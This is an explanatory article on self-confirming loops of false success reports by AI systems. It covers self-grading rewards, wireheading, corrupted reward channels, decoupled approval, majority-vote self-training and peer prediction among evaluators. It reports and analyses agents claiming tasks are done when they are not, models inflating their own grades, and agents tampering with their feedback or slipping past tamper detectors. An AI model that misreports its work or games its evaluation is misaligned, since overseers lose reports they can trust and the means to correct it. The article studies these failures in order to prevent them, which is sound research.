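# Whether AI systems can reliably sustain self-confirming loops of false good reports

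## What a self-confirming loop of good reports is

A self-confirming loop of good reports is a process in which an AI system's report that its work succeeded helps bring about the next such report, whether or not the work succeeded. These all-clear reports include "done", "no problems found", and a high mark that a model gives its own answer. They may be true, but they become a problem when people or programs act on them in a way that makes further all-clear reports more likely and errors less likely to be found.

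The loop has four parts. A system does some work, such as repairing a program or summarising an article. Usually the same system then reports on that work. A judge, which may be a person, a second model or the model that did the work, reaches a verdict. The verdict then has a consequence. During training, this is usually a reward or a decision about which of the model's outputs to train it on next. Once a system is in use, the consequence more often affects checking. Someone may close the task, or a supervisor who has read fifty clean reports may stop opening the files behind new ones. The consequence closes the loop because it changes the conditions under which the system makes its next report.

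### An agent that completes 70 tasks and reports 100

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, completes 70 of 100 tasks but reports "done" on all 100. A second agent completes all 100 and reports the same. The ground truth (the actual state of the work, established without using the system's own account) differs between them by 30 tasks, but a reader who has only the reports cannot tell the agents apart.

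In probability theory, a report carries information only if it is more likely in one state of affairs than in another. The first agent writes "done" with probability 1 whether or not the task is complete, so its "done" should leave a reader's estimate unchanged. Someone who already knew that this agent finishes 70% of its tasks should still put the chance for any single task at 70% after reading the report on it, and a thousand more such reports would add nothing. The agent's grade inflation, its average self-grade minus its average true score, is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30. A reader can't calculate this from the reports alone, because they don't include the true score.

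Suppose an agent reports success on all of a hundred tasks but has failed 30 of them. If the reader inspects ten tasks at random, the chance of missing every failure is about 2%. If the reader instead takes the clean reports as a sign of quality and inspects only two tasks in the next batch, the chance of finding nothing wrong rises to about 49%, even though the agent performs as before. A clean inspection would then seem like a good reason to inspect even less, and the agent's record would improve while its work stayed the same.

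### How a reward can hold a false report in place

The same thing can happen during training. Describing it takes a few technical terms, for which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. For a language model, the action is the text it writes, including any commands to its tools. A reward is a number that scores the action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts so that actions with better-than-average rewards become more likely.

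In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from ground truth, because a computer can check an answer against a key or run tests. Essays have no answer key, so developers use a proxy measure, something easier to obtain that they expect to rise and fall with the quality they want. Yang and colleagues count scores from language-model judges as proxies. A self-grade, the score a model gives its own output, is also a proxy, but an unusual one because it comes from the model being measured.

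An equilibrium is a state that a process leaves unchanged once it gets there. The equilibrium is stable if the process also returns to it after a small disturbance. The difference between the two shows up in the arithmetic of a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

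advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model fails a task in all eight attempts but ends each one with "done", and the reward is the model's own verdict, 1 for "done" and 0 for admitting failure. Every attempt earns 1, the same as the average, so the rewards give training no direction in which to move the policy. This equilibrium is stable. If one of the eight attempts admits the failure, it earns 0 against an average of 0.875, which gives it an advantage of about −2.6, while each false "done" gets about +0.4. Training then makes admissions rarer, and the model returns to eight false reports out of eight.

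Change the reward so that it pays 1 only when the report matches the ground truth. Eight false reports now earn 0 each, the numerators are again all zero, and the state is again an equilibrium. But a single admission earns 1, its advantage is about +2.6, and training moves the policy away from the false report. So the false state can sit still under either reward and withstands a disturbance under only one of them. (The calculation leaves out a penalty that GRPO normally includes for straying from a reference version of the model. The penalty could slow the movement in either direction.)

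### Reward hacking, wireheading, mistakes and lies

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. An example is a program that passes the tests in its test suite but fails on every other input. Wireheading is reward hacking by controlling the measurement itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the name to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. Designers can address ordinary reward hacking with a better measure, but this does not help against wireheading, which requires them to remove the system's control over the measurement.

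The line between reward hacking and measurement tampering is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Africa and Ting describe a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They classify this as reward hacking, but one could also say that the gripper interfered with the camera's view, which comes close to measurement tampering. A self-grade used directly as the reward is a clearer case, because no instrument stands between the model's grade and its reward. Africa and Ting prove that, under a few simple assumptions, the top grade always earns the most reward.

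The loop works whether a false all-clear report is an honest mistake or deliberate, because reward and selection act on the report and not on the reason for it. A model may run the wrong set of tests and take the result at face value, or it may register the failure and report success anyway to gain something. In the GRPO example, it made no difference why the seven attempts ended in "done". Anyone deciding how far to trust the system will still want to know whether a false report was deliberate.

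There is also evidence that AI systems can be lenient towards their own work without planning to be. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes, and varied how the conversation presented each action. Models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation. Telling them that they had written it had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had just generated the action, so some kind of recognition probably plays a part, but a model can recognise its own work without intending to favour it. Researchers had worried about such leniency mainly in "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue their own aims and might protect copies of themselves. The paper concludes that much weaker systems that aren't scheming can cause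 some of the same problems.

### Four conditions for a self-confirming loop

An AI system that reliably sustains a loop of false good reports has to do more than make false reports. Four conditions must hold together:

1. The report is false: the system gives the all-clear in cases where the ground truth contradicts it.
2. The report feeds back into what people or programs reward, keep or check.
3. The state survives small disturbances, such as an occasional admission of failure or an unannounced inspection.
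4. The pattern recurs across tasks, models and repeated runs.

False reports, however frequent, meet only the condition of falsity. The agent with 70 completed tasks is at first only unreliable, and it would stay that way if nobody acted on its reports. Feedback begins when the reader cuts the inspections from ten to two. Whether the loop then lasts depends on what the reader does after finding a failure. It survives if the reader repairs that one task and keeps to two inspections, but probably ends if the reader goes back to ten. A single training run in which self-grades climb to the maximum and return there after every disturbance would show that a loop is possible. It would not establish recurrence, because another model, or the same model on other tasks, might not end up in the same place.

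There is no general definition of a "small" disturbance. A loop that persists when one report in eight is honest may still break down when somebody inspects one task in ten, so a claim that a loop is stable is of little use unless it specifies the disturbance.

### Where AI systems judge their own work today

The feedback condition matters in practice because developers often don't keep the worker and the judge separate. In training, the main motive is a shortage of ground truth. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points to the high cost of human supervision and the difficulty of obtaining reliable answers once models match experts in a field. It surveys methods, many from 2025, that work without an answer key. One of these, TTRL, samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that agree with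 it. Others, such as RLIF and RENT, reward the model for confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Agreement and confidence serve as the good reports in these methods, even though the model never has to write that all is well.

In other designs, the model explicitly judges its own output. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "self-reward" for designs in which a model improves on feedback from itself, including one in which the model both writes and scores its own training data. Large commercial models now use the practice too. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that on tasks whose results are hard to check, the model being trained also judges its own attempts, guided by written scoring criteria and a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek also trains the judging by reinforcement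 learning and calls the resulting scores highly robust, though this is a developer's assessment of its own method.

Many designs combine the model's judgement of itself with an outside check. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns models that reason about sound, a copy of the model compares its candidate lines of reasoning in pairs, and the reward combines the result with a separate term for whether the outcome was correct. Because the candidates are compared in pairs, the model cannot declare all of them winners. *StraTA* (2026) rewards an agent for the outcome and adds, at a small weight, the agent's judgement of its own individual steps. The accuracy of these judgements rose from 72.6% at the start of training to 90.1% at the 50th training step. Accuracy was measured against another language model, GPT-5.5, and 50 steps are few, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-judgement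 gets worse whenever it earns a reward.

For agents in everyday use, the verdict usually decides whether work stops. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a "Goal" mode, in which the user states an outcome and the agent keeps working until it is true. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model may mark the goal complete, but only after checking the objective against test results, logs or other concrete evidence. Anthropic's Claude Code stops by default when Claude, the working model, judges the work done. Under its goal command, described in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and makes that decision. VentureBeat's May 2026 report on the command opened with a case of what both companies want to prevent. An agent had finished moving code to a new system and every indicator was green, but several pieces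 had never compiled, and it took days for anyone to notice.

A second model does not by itself supply ground truth. Claude Code's evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what Claude has brought into the conversation. It sees test output if Claude has run the tests there, which is much better evidence than a bare claim. But if Claude has only written that the work is complete, the evaluator has no more to go on than the reader with 100 reports of "done".

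In March 2026, Anthropic described a related problem in an engineering project. Its agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, so the engineer had a separate agent judge the finished application by clicking through it as a user would. At first, this agent found real faults but approved the work anyway. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of comparing its verdicts with a person's and rewriting its instructions, and it still missed some bugs.

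## Theory of systems that set their own reward

Well before language models began to grade themselves, theorists asked what a system would do if it controlled the evidence of its own success. The best-known version of the question is in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined an agent that observes everything through a "delusion box", a device it can program. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. At each step the agent chooses both an action in the outside world and a program for the box, so it can change the world or just what it sees of it. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward.

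### Which agents would use a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it would program the box to show the top reward of 1 at every step. A goal-seeking agent counts its goal as reached when its observations match a certain pattern, so it would have the box display that pattern as soon as this was quicker than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it would use the box to replace its observations of a complicated world with a predictable sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many wrong theories of its environment as it can. It was the only one of the four that would not use the box consistently, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from output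 it had programmed itself.

Even the reinforcement-learning agent must be fairly sure that the box exists before it uses it. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward for honest work. Using the box earns at least P × 1. Leaving it alone earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because Ring and Orseau make the generous assumption that honest work earns a perfect reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may be better at lower values of P. This threshold is 77% for an agent whose honest work earns 0.7 and 56% for one whose honest work earns 0.2, so an agent that does its job badly starts using the box on weaker evidence that it exists.

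The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can let all other information through, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to their environment. This difference bears on whether a false good report would last. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to alter the agent's code. They argued that under certain conditions the reinforcement-learning agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to keep its code intact, since its reward stays at 1 as long as nobody changes the code. Such an agent would try to prevent disturbances as well as recover from them. These arguments concern machines that nobody can build, and Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" rather than theorems.

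*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that designers can avoid the problem by defining what the agent maximises over its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose goal is for a program to compile then gains nothing by faking a message that it compiled. This approach requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first, such as by picking up a pistol that it mistakes for a hair dryer. Common training methods give designers no direct way to follow this advice, because they use a number that has to come from some measurement.

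### Why the top self-grade earns the most

A language model that sets its own reward doesn't need to program a box. In the model of Africa and Ting, each action is a pair: an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1. The designers want to reward the true quality of y, but the reward that reaches the training algorithm is g. The proof that the top grade always wins rests on three assumptions:

1. Some action earns the maximum reward of 1. Here, any answer with g = 1 will do.
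2. Honest work earns at most r_task on average, a figure below 1.
3. The maximal-reward action is available in every situation.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward one step ahead counts γ times its size, a reward two steps ahead γ² times. Giving the top grade at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because no single reward exceeds 1. Now let the model work honestly for one step and afterwards do whatever earns the most. It receives at most r_task for the honest step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything that follows. The honest step therefore costs at least

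1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

which is positive for every value of γ. With r_task = 0.7, each honest step costs at least 0.3. If γ is 0.9, permanent top grades earn 10, a single honest step at the start lowers this to at most 9.7, and permanent honesty earns at most 7.

The result concerns the grade g and does not determine the answer y. A good answer and a page of nonsense earn the same reward if both carry the grade 1. A model could keep doing good work under this reward, and many of its top grades would then be true, but a reader could not tell which ones.

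The cost of honesty can also be very uneven. Suppose that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that the model gets 70% right and knows which ones. An honest grade costs it nothing on those answers and a full point on each of the others. The average is still 0.3, but all of the pressure falls on admissions of failure. (This case stretches the second assumption, since honest work sometimes earns the full 1.)

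### What a learner can know about a corrupted reward

Rewards can also be wrong in only some situations, for reasons unrelated to self-grading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general model of this. Each situation, or "state", has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the true one into the observed one. One example in the paper is an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, although it lost every race.

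If any corruption function is possible, no learner can recover the true reward. The proof pairs every world with a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so 0.8 becomes 0.2. The second world's corruption function is chosen so that the observed rewards are the same in both. An agent therefore can't tell which world it is in and acts the same way in each. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it gets 80 in one, it gets 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues derive from this that any policy's worst-case shortfall, measured against an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

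Limiting the corruption isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that at most q states are corrupt and that all others show their true reward. They could still construct cases in which an agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and has no incentive to inflate it. With ten potentially corrupt states, the long-run shortfall is 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. An ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other evidence that could reveal the reward is inflated.

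Decoupled feedback, which the action being judged cannot influence, removes this restriction. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent can learn the value of one state while in another. For example, if a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, the robot could leave and ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Their smallest example has two states, here called A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one of them is corrupt. The agent observes 0 for A and 1 for B. With ordinary feedback it sees A's value only in A and B's only in B, while with decoupled feedback it sees both values in each place. For every possible truth, one can work out which states would have to be corrupt to produce these observations:

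| True rewards | Corrupt states needed with ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed with decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 | none | none |
| A = 0, B = 0 | B | A and B |
| A = 1, B = 1 | A | A and B |
| A = 1, B = 0 | A and B | A and B |

Ordinary feedback rules out only the bottom row, so the agent cannot tell whether B has any real value. Decoupled feedback leaves only the top row.

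In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, so that the correct observations outnumber the corrupt ones. With q = 1, this requires three observers, though two are enough in the example because they agree. The guarantee depends on q being a true upper limit on the number of corrupt states. If copies of one model judge one another's work, they may share the same faults, and corrupt observers may then be in the majority.

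*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proves that learning from the majority goes permanently wrong when most evaluators share a bias towards the wrong action. It proposes occasionally testing the evaluators against independently known facts and giving less weight to those that disagree with the facts. In the paper's theory, this recovers the true objective even if 80% of the evaluators are adversarial, provided that the truthful ones match the known facts better on average. The correction therefore depends on a small amount of ground truth from outside the group of evaluators.

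Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent without such a cross-check choose at random among high-reward states instead of always taking the highest. This helps if few of those states are corrupt. It would do little for a model that grades itself, because the model can give any answer the top grade.

### How decoupled approval works

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a practical training method. In place of a reward for results, a supervisor gives approval, a rating of how good an action is with its later consequences taken into account. Each training step then runs as follows:

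1. The policy draws two actions independently, one to carry out and one to ask about (the "query").
2. The agent carries out the action chosen for that purpose.
3. The supervisor rates the query. Whatever the agent has just done may distort the rating on its way back.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the rating that arrives, and ignores the action that the agent carried out.

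Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. Initially, it does each half the time. If training rates the action the agent carried out, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupling, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. It has therefore pressed the button half the time whichever action it asks about, which raises both ratings by 5 on average, to 6 for working and 5 for pressing the button. The true difference of 1 remains, so training moves the agent towards work.

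The proof requires the button to add the same amount whatever the query, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button instead adds 10 only when the query is about the button. If the agent presses it with probability p, the button's average rating is 10p, against 1 for work. Training still eliminates pressing if p starts below 0.1, but makes it ever more common if p starts above 0.1. Honest work and constant tampering are therefore both stable equilibria.

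Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. Agents trained by standard reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and scored 1.0 on average, compared with 14.8 for an agent that could not reach its feedback. Approval without decoupling reduced tampering to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%. This matched the rate for the agent that could not reach its feedback and so gained nothing by moving the blocks. Penalizing tampering detected by a trained neural network did not help, because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. The results average only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor in this test was unusually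 well informed.

Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that optimises only its next rating gains nothing by setting up later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to satisfy. The model did not develop this habit under the paper's method, which rewards each step by its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness. However, the method cannot prevent a hack that needs only a single step, such as an agent giving itself the grade 1.

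### From the best policy to the trained model

Africa and Ting's proof identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training only reinforces behaviour that the model happens to try and that earns more than average. This is an obstacle for many kinds of wireheading, since a robot would have to stumble on a way of hijacking its sensor before training could reinforce it. But a self-grading model only has to write a high grade, which it probably does now and then anyway. Whenever the grades in a group of attempts differ, training favours the higher ones, so there is pressure towards high grades from the beginning.

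The size of the gain hardly matters in GRPO, because the method divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If seven attempts are graded 1 and one is graded 0.99, training discourages the lowest attempt as strongly as if it had been graded 0. By the proof's standard, a model whose honest work deserves 0.99 would gain almost nothing by inflating its grade, but GRPO would still push it towards the top grade.

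Training can't reinforce an inflated grade that a model never tries, but even very rare attempts can be enough. If one attempt in a thousand carries an inflated grade, a group of eight attempts will contain one less than 1% of the time, but a thousand such groups will almost certainly contain at least one, and reinforcing it makes the next more likely. Everitt and colleagues confirmed in a small simulated grid that a standard learning algorithm can find a corrupt reward on its own. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while between one and four other tiles were really worth 0.9. After a million steps, the algorithm's average observed reward was about 0.92, and its true reward was about 0.03 at best. The grid was small enough to explore completely, unlike the set of things a language model can write.

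A penalty for inflation changes the result more reliably than a lack of exploration does. If each inflated grade carries a penalty of c, it earns 1 − c, and honest work worth 0.7 is better once c exceeds 0.3. The penalty might be a deduction for inaccurate grades or the loss of future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a false top grade that ended the run would earn 1 in total, whereas continued honest work could earn up to 7. Whether a designer can impose such a penalty depends on how often somebody checks the grades.

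Preventing inflation only part of the time is less effective. Suppose an outside grader replaces the self-grade on half of the tasks. Work worth 0.7 earns 0.7 on those tasks and up to 1 on the rest, so a model that always inflates averages up to 0.85, against 0.7 for an honest one. The model now has a reason to work well, but it still has no reason to grade itself accurately, because the outside grader ignores g.

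### Motives that decoupling does not reach

Complete decoupling has the same gap. If the reward does not depend on g at all, training gives the model no incentive to raise the grade, but it also does not correct any existing tendency to inflate it. Uesato and colleagues similarly expect decoupled agents not to pursue tampering, but do not expect them to actively avoid it.

Africa and Ting add that a model which understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, whether they deploy it and which of its outputs they use for further training. A slight preference for any of these outcomes would be enough, because a reward that does not depend on the grade does not penalize inflating it. The concern is hypothetical. The model would have to value such outcomes and connect its grades with them, and Africa and Ting conclude that the models they trained exploited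 the grade only when the reward gave them an explicit incentive. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that their own method removes the incentive that training creates but not a motive that the model has acquired in some other way.

Reports can also shape later training without any such motive. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between a model's outputs determine its reward. It distinguishes tampering that aims at a higher reward from a process in which the outputs steer what later training reinforces. The second process can happen when a bias correlates with quality, even if the model is unaware that it is being trained. If a model's better answers also tend to come with more confident all-clear reports, people who pick those answers would be rewarding the confidence too.

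Everitt and colleagues assume that each state's corruption stays the same over time, so their results do not settle such cases. They list as an open question what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption. For example, if a supervisor checks less after every clean report, each report affects how accurately the next one is judged.

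## Theory of how agreement or trust keeps a false report stable

A false report can last even when the system making it has no control over its reward. Other reports may agree with it, and training or payment may reward the agreement. Or the person in charge may trust the report and stop looking at the work. In each case, the loop is more dependable if the false report can survive larger disturbances.

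### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

He and colleagues prove a "sharpening" theorem about TTRL, which gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the model's most common one. Under two assumptions, repeated training moves all of the model's probability onto the answer that was most common at the start.

Let p be the probability that the model gives this answer. In each round, training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood at the start of that round. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If the round reaches the best possible balance, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a fixed factor:

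new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

With β = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and an answer that starts at 30% rises to 54%, 76%, 90% and 96% in four rounds. The combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks each round to e^(−1/β) of its previous size, here about 37%. Real training is slower because it usually takes only a partial step each round, but work by He and colleagues shows that it ends in the same place if every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The model still reaches the winning answer by various lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as before training.

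One of the two assumptions is that every step makes such progress. The other is that the most common answer stays the same from round to round. Whether it does depends on how many answers the model samples. Suppose the model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%. With 1,024 samples, the second answer wins the vote less than once in a thousand rounds. With eight samples, it wins about 39% of the time if ties are broken at random. To check the assumption, He and colleagues used 1,024 samples, but they normally train with eight. So when two answers start close together, chance in the early rounds can determine which one takes over.

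The penalty fails to stop the process because its reference point moves with the model. If training always measured the distance from the original model, the answer in the example would stop at 54%. But a fixed reference point prevents the drift only if the penalty is heavy. With β = 0.1, the same answer would stop at 99.99%.

The theorem holds whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer 25% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. As training proceeds, agreement climbs towards 100% and accuracy falls from 25% to zero. If the 30% answer were the right one, agreement would climb in the same way but accuracy would rise to 100%, so a developer who watches only the reward could not tell the two cases apart.

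Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself reinforces whichever verdict it already gives most often, good or bad. If it calls a faulty piece of work "fine" in 60% of its samples, training leads it to say "fine" every time, whereas if it says "faulty" in 60% of them, it ends up always reporting the fault. Self-agreement therefore sustains a false good report only where the model already tended to give one.

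### How much exploration prevents collapse

Training often includes some exploration, meaning any part of the reward or the training objective that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much of it is enough. Their model follows a single question with n possible answers. The language model gives each answer i a score z_i, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities p_i that add up to 1. Training changes each score at the rate

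p_i (p_i − S) + c (1/n − p_i)

In the first term, the reward for answer i is p_i, the chance that another sample gives the same answer. S is the average reward, p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n². This term makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The second term moves the probability of every answer towards 1/n, and c sets how strongly it does so.

If ten answers start at 10% each and chance raises one of them by a small amount d, the agreement reward raises that answer's score at a rate of about 0.1 × d, while exploration lowers it at a rate of c × d. The lead grows if c is below 0.10 and disappears if c is above it. This is the lower of two boundaries that Hwang and Hwang derive, and for n answers it is 1/n.

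A larger lead is harder to reverse. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

For ten answers and M = 0.3, this gives c = 0.233. The right-hand side is largest at M = 0.5, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.278 for ten answers. No leading answer can hold its position against stronger exploration than that. The formula also gives the probability at which a leader finally settles:

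| Exploration strength c | Leader that starts at 30% | Leader that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | rises to 95% | rises to 95% |
| 0.20 | rises to 76% | rises to 76% |
| 0.25 | falls to 10% | rises to 66% |
| 0.30 | falls to 10% | falls to 10% |

When exploration is below 1/n, the only stable states are collapsed ones, in which a single answer holds more than half of the probability. Above n/(4(n − 1)), only the uniform state is stable. Between these boundaries both kinds of state are stable, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches. For example, exploration of 0.25 would prevent collapse if the leading answer stood at 30%, but would not reverse it if added after that answer had reached 60%.

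With two possible answers, such as "fine" and "faulty", both boundaries equal 0.5, so there is no middle range. As the number of possible answers grows, the lower boundary approaches zero and the upper one approaches 0.25, so the starting point matters over almost the whole range.

These figures do not carry over directly to TTRL. Its majority vote gives the full reward to the most common answer even when that answer's lead is tiny, so exploration has to be stronger. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for majority vote, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 when the reward is the share of the other 15 samples that agree. TTRL also penalizes straying from a reference model, with a weight of 0.001. In their rough comparison of this penalty with exploration of this kind, the penalty is far below the lower boundary.

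An exploration bonus also needs a larger weight if the developer adds it after GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. One common bonus favors rare answers by adding −log(N/G) to the reward for an answer that N of the G samples give. In a nearly collapsed group of eight, seven samples give the leading answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other sample earns 0. The rare answer's bonus is larger by log 7, or 1.95, so its total is higher if the bonus has a weight above 1/1.95 = 0.514. But dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.33, increases the reward gap from 1 to about 3.02. A bonus added after the division therefore needs a weight above 1.55 to reverse a collapse. In Hwang and Hwang's training runs, the weight needed to prevent collapse was two to four times as high after the division as before it.

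Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. In this theory, it changes only the speed of collapse, provided that training computes its probabilities at the same temperature.

### Why exploration does not correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that this kind of exploration cannot change the order of the answers, because it treats them all alike. Suppose the wrong answer starts at 30% and the right one at 25%. To overtake, the right answer would first have to become equally probable. But the equations treat equally probable answers identically and allow only one past for any given state, so two answers that are equal at any time must always have been equal. These two started unequal, so the wrong answer stays ahead.

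Exploration can still produce the right answer in some samples, and a reliable checker could then pick it out. With ten answers and c = 0.05, a collapsed model gives each of the nine losing answers about 0.5% of the time, so 32 samples contain the right one with a probability of about 15%. In the uniform state, where exploration has dissolved the wrong majority, the probability is 97%. But that much exploration also erases whatever the model had learned about the question, so it gives the right answer only 10% of the time, down from 25% at the start.

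A signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier, can break the false state, but it must be much stronger if it arrives after collapse. If the reward is the chance of agreement, the wrong answer initially gets 0.30 and the right one 0.25, so a bonus of just over 0.05 for correct answers gives the right one the higher reward. After collapse at c = 0.05, the wrong answer gets 0.953 and the right one 0.005, so the bonus has to exceed 0.948. The model also has to produce the right answer sometimes, because otherwise the bonus is never applied.

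The proof that answers keep their order applies to the average course of training on one question. Sampling noise can reorder answers that are nearly tied. A real model also uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question affects its answers to others. When Hwang and Hwang trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, and its answers to some questions switched to another letter after they had settled. Shared parameters can therefore displace a false answer or spread one to other questions. A model that reports "fine" on most of its tasks might start to do so on tasks where it used to report faults.

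### Paying evaluators to agree

Even when several separate evaluators replace one model's agreement with itself, without ground truth their pay can depend only on one another's reports. Economists call the design of such payments peer prediction. They developed it for people, such as students who grade each other's essays. For language models, the payment would be a reward in training.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's tasks are faulty and that two evaluators each judge a task correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If they report honestly, they agree on 82% of tasks, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they are paid 1 for each agreement, they earn an average of 0.82 per task. If both always answer "fine" without looking, they agree every time and earn 1 per task, even though 20% of their reports are false.

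Two evaluators who always say "fine" are in an uninformative equilibrium, where reports do not depend on what the evaluators saw and neither evaluator gains by changing alone. If one always says "fine", the other earns nothing by reporting a fault. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), every peer-prediction scheme has some uninformative equilibrium, and in the early schemes it often paid better than honesty. The two evaluators would earn just as much if they both always said "faulty". But honest evaluators in the example say "fine" on about 74% of tasks, so a lazy evaluator who joins them does better by always saying "fine".

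Honesty can be an equilibrium too. An evaluator who sees a fault can expect an honest colleague to see one in 65% of such cases (0.17/0.26), so reporting it earns more on average than keeping quiet. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls signals self-dominating when whatever one evaluator sees is also what the other most likely saw. This property fails when faults are rare. If only 5% of tasks are faulty, most sightings of a fault are mistakes, and an honest colleague also sees a fault in just 36% of cases. The evaluator then earns more by keeping quiet. Paying for agreement therefore discourages reports of faults once an agent is good enough that fewer than 10% of its tasks are faulty.

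Even at 20%, honesty is the more fragile of the two equilibria. Suppose a large pool of evaluators is paired at random, and some are honest while the others always say "fine". Reporting a fault is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to report it too, which requires more than 76% of the pool to be honest. Below that share, every honest evaluator has a reason to switch to "fine". Once the pool has settled on "always fine", one or two honest newcomers would not change it.

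### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a better payment in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues analyse and extend. It needs at least three tasks:

1. Both evaluators judge task A. The first also judges task B, and the second also judges task C.
2. Each receives 1 if their reports on A agree.
3. Each loses 1 if the first evaluator's report on B matches the second's report on C.

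Reports on two different tasks can match only by chance or because the evaluators tend to say the same thing about everything. In the example, an honest evaluator says "fine" with probability 0.74 and "faulty" with probability 0.26, so two honest reports on different tasks match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. Honest evaluators therefore earn 0.820 − 0.615 = 0.205 on average. Evaluators who always say "fine" match both on A and across B and C, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

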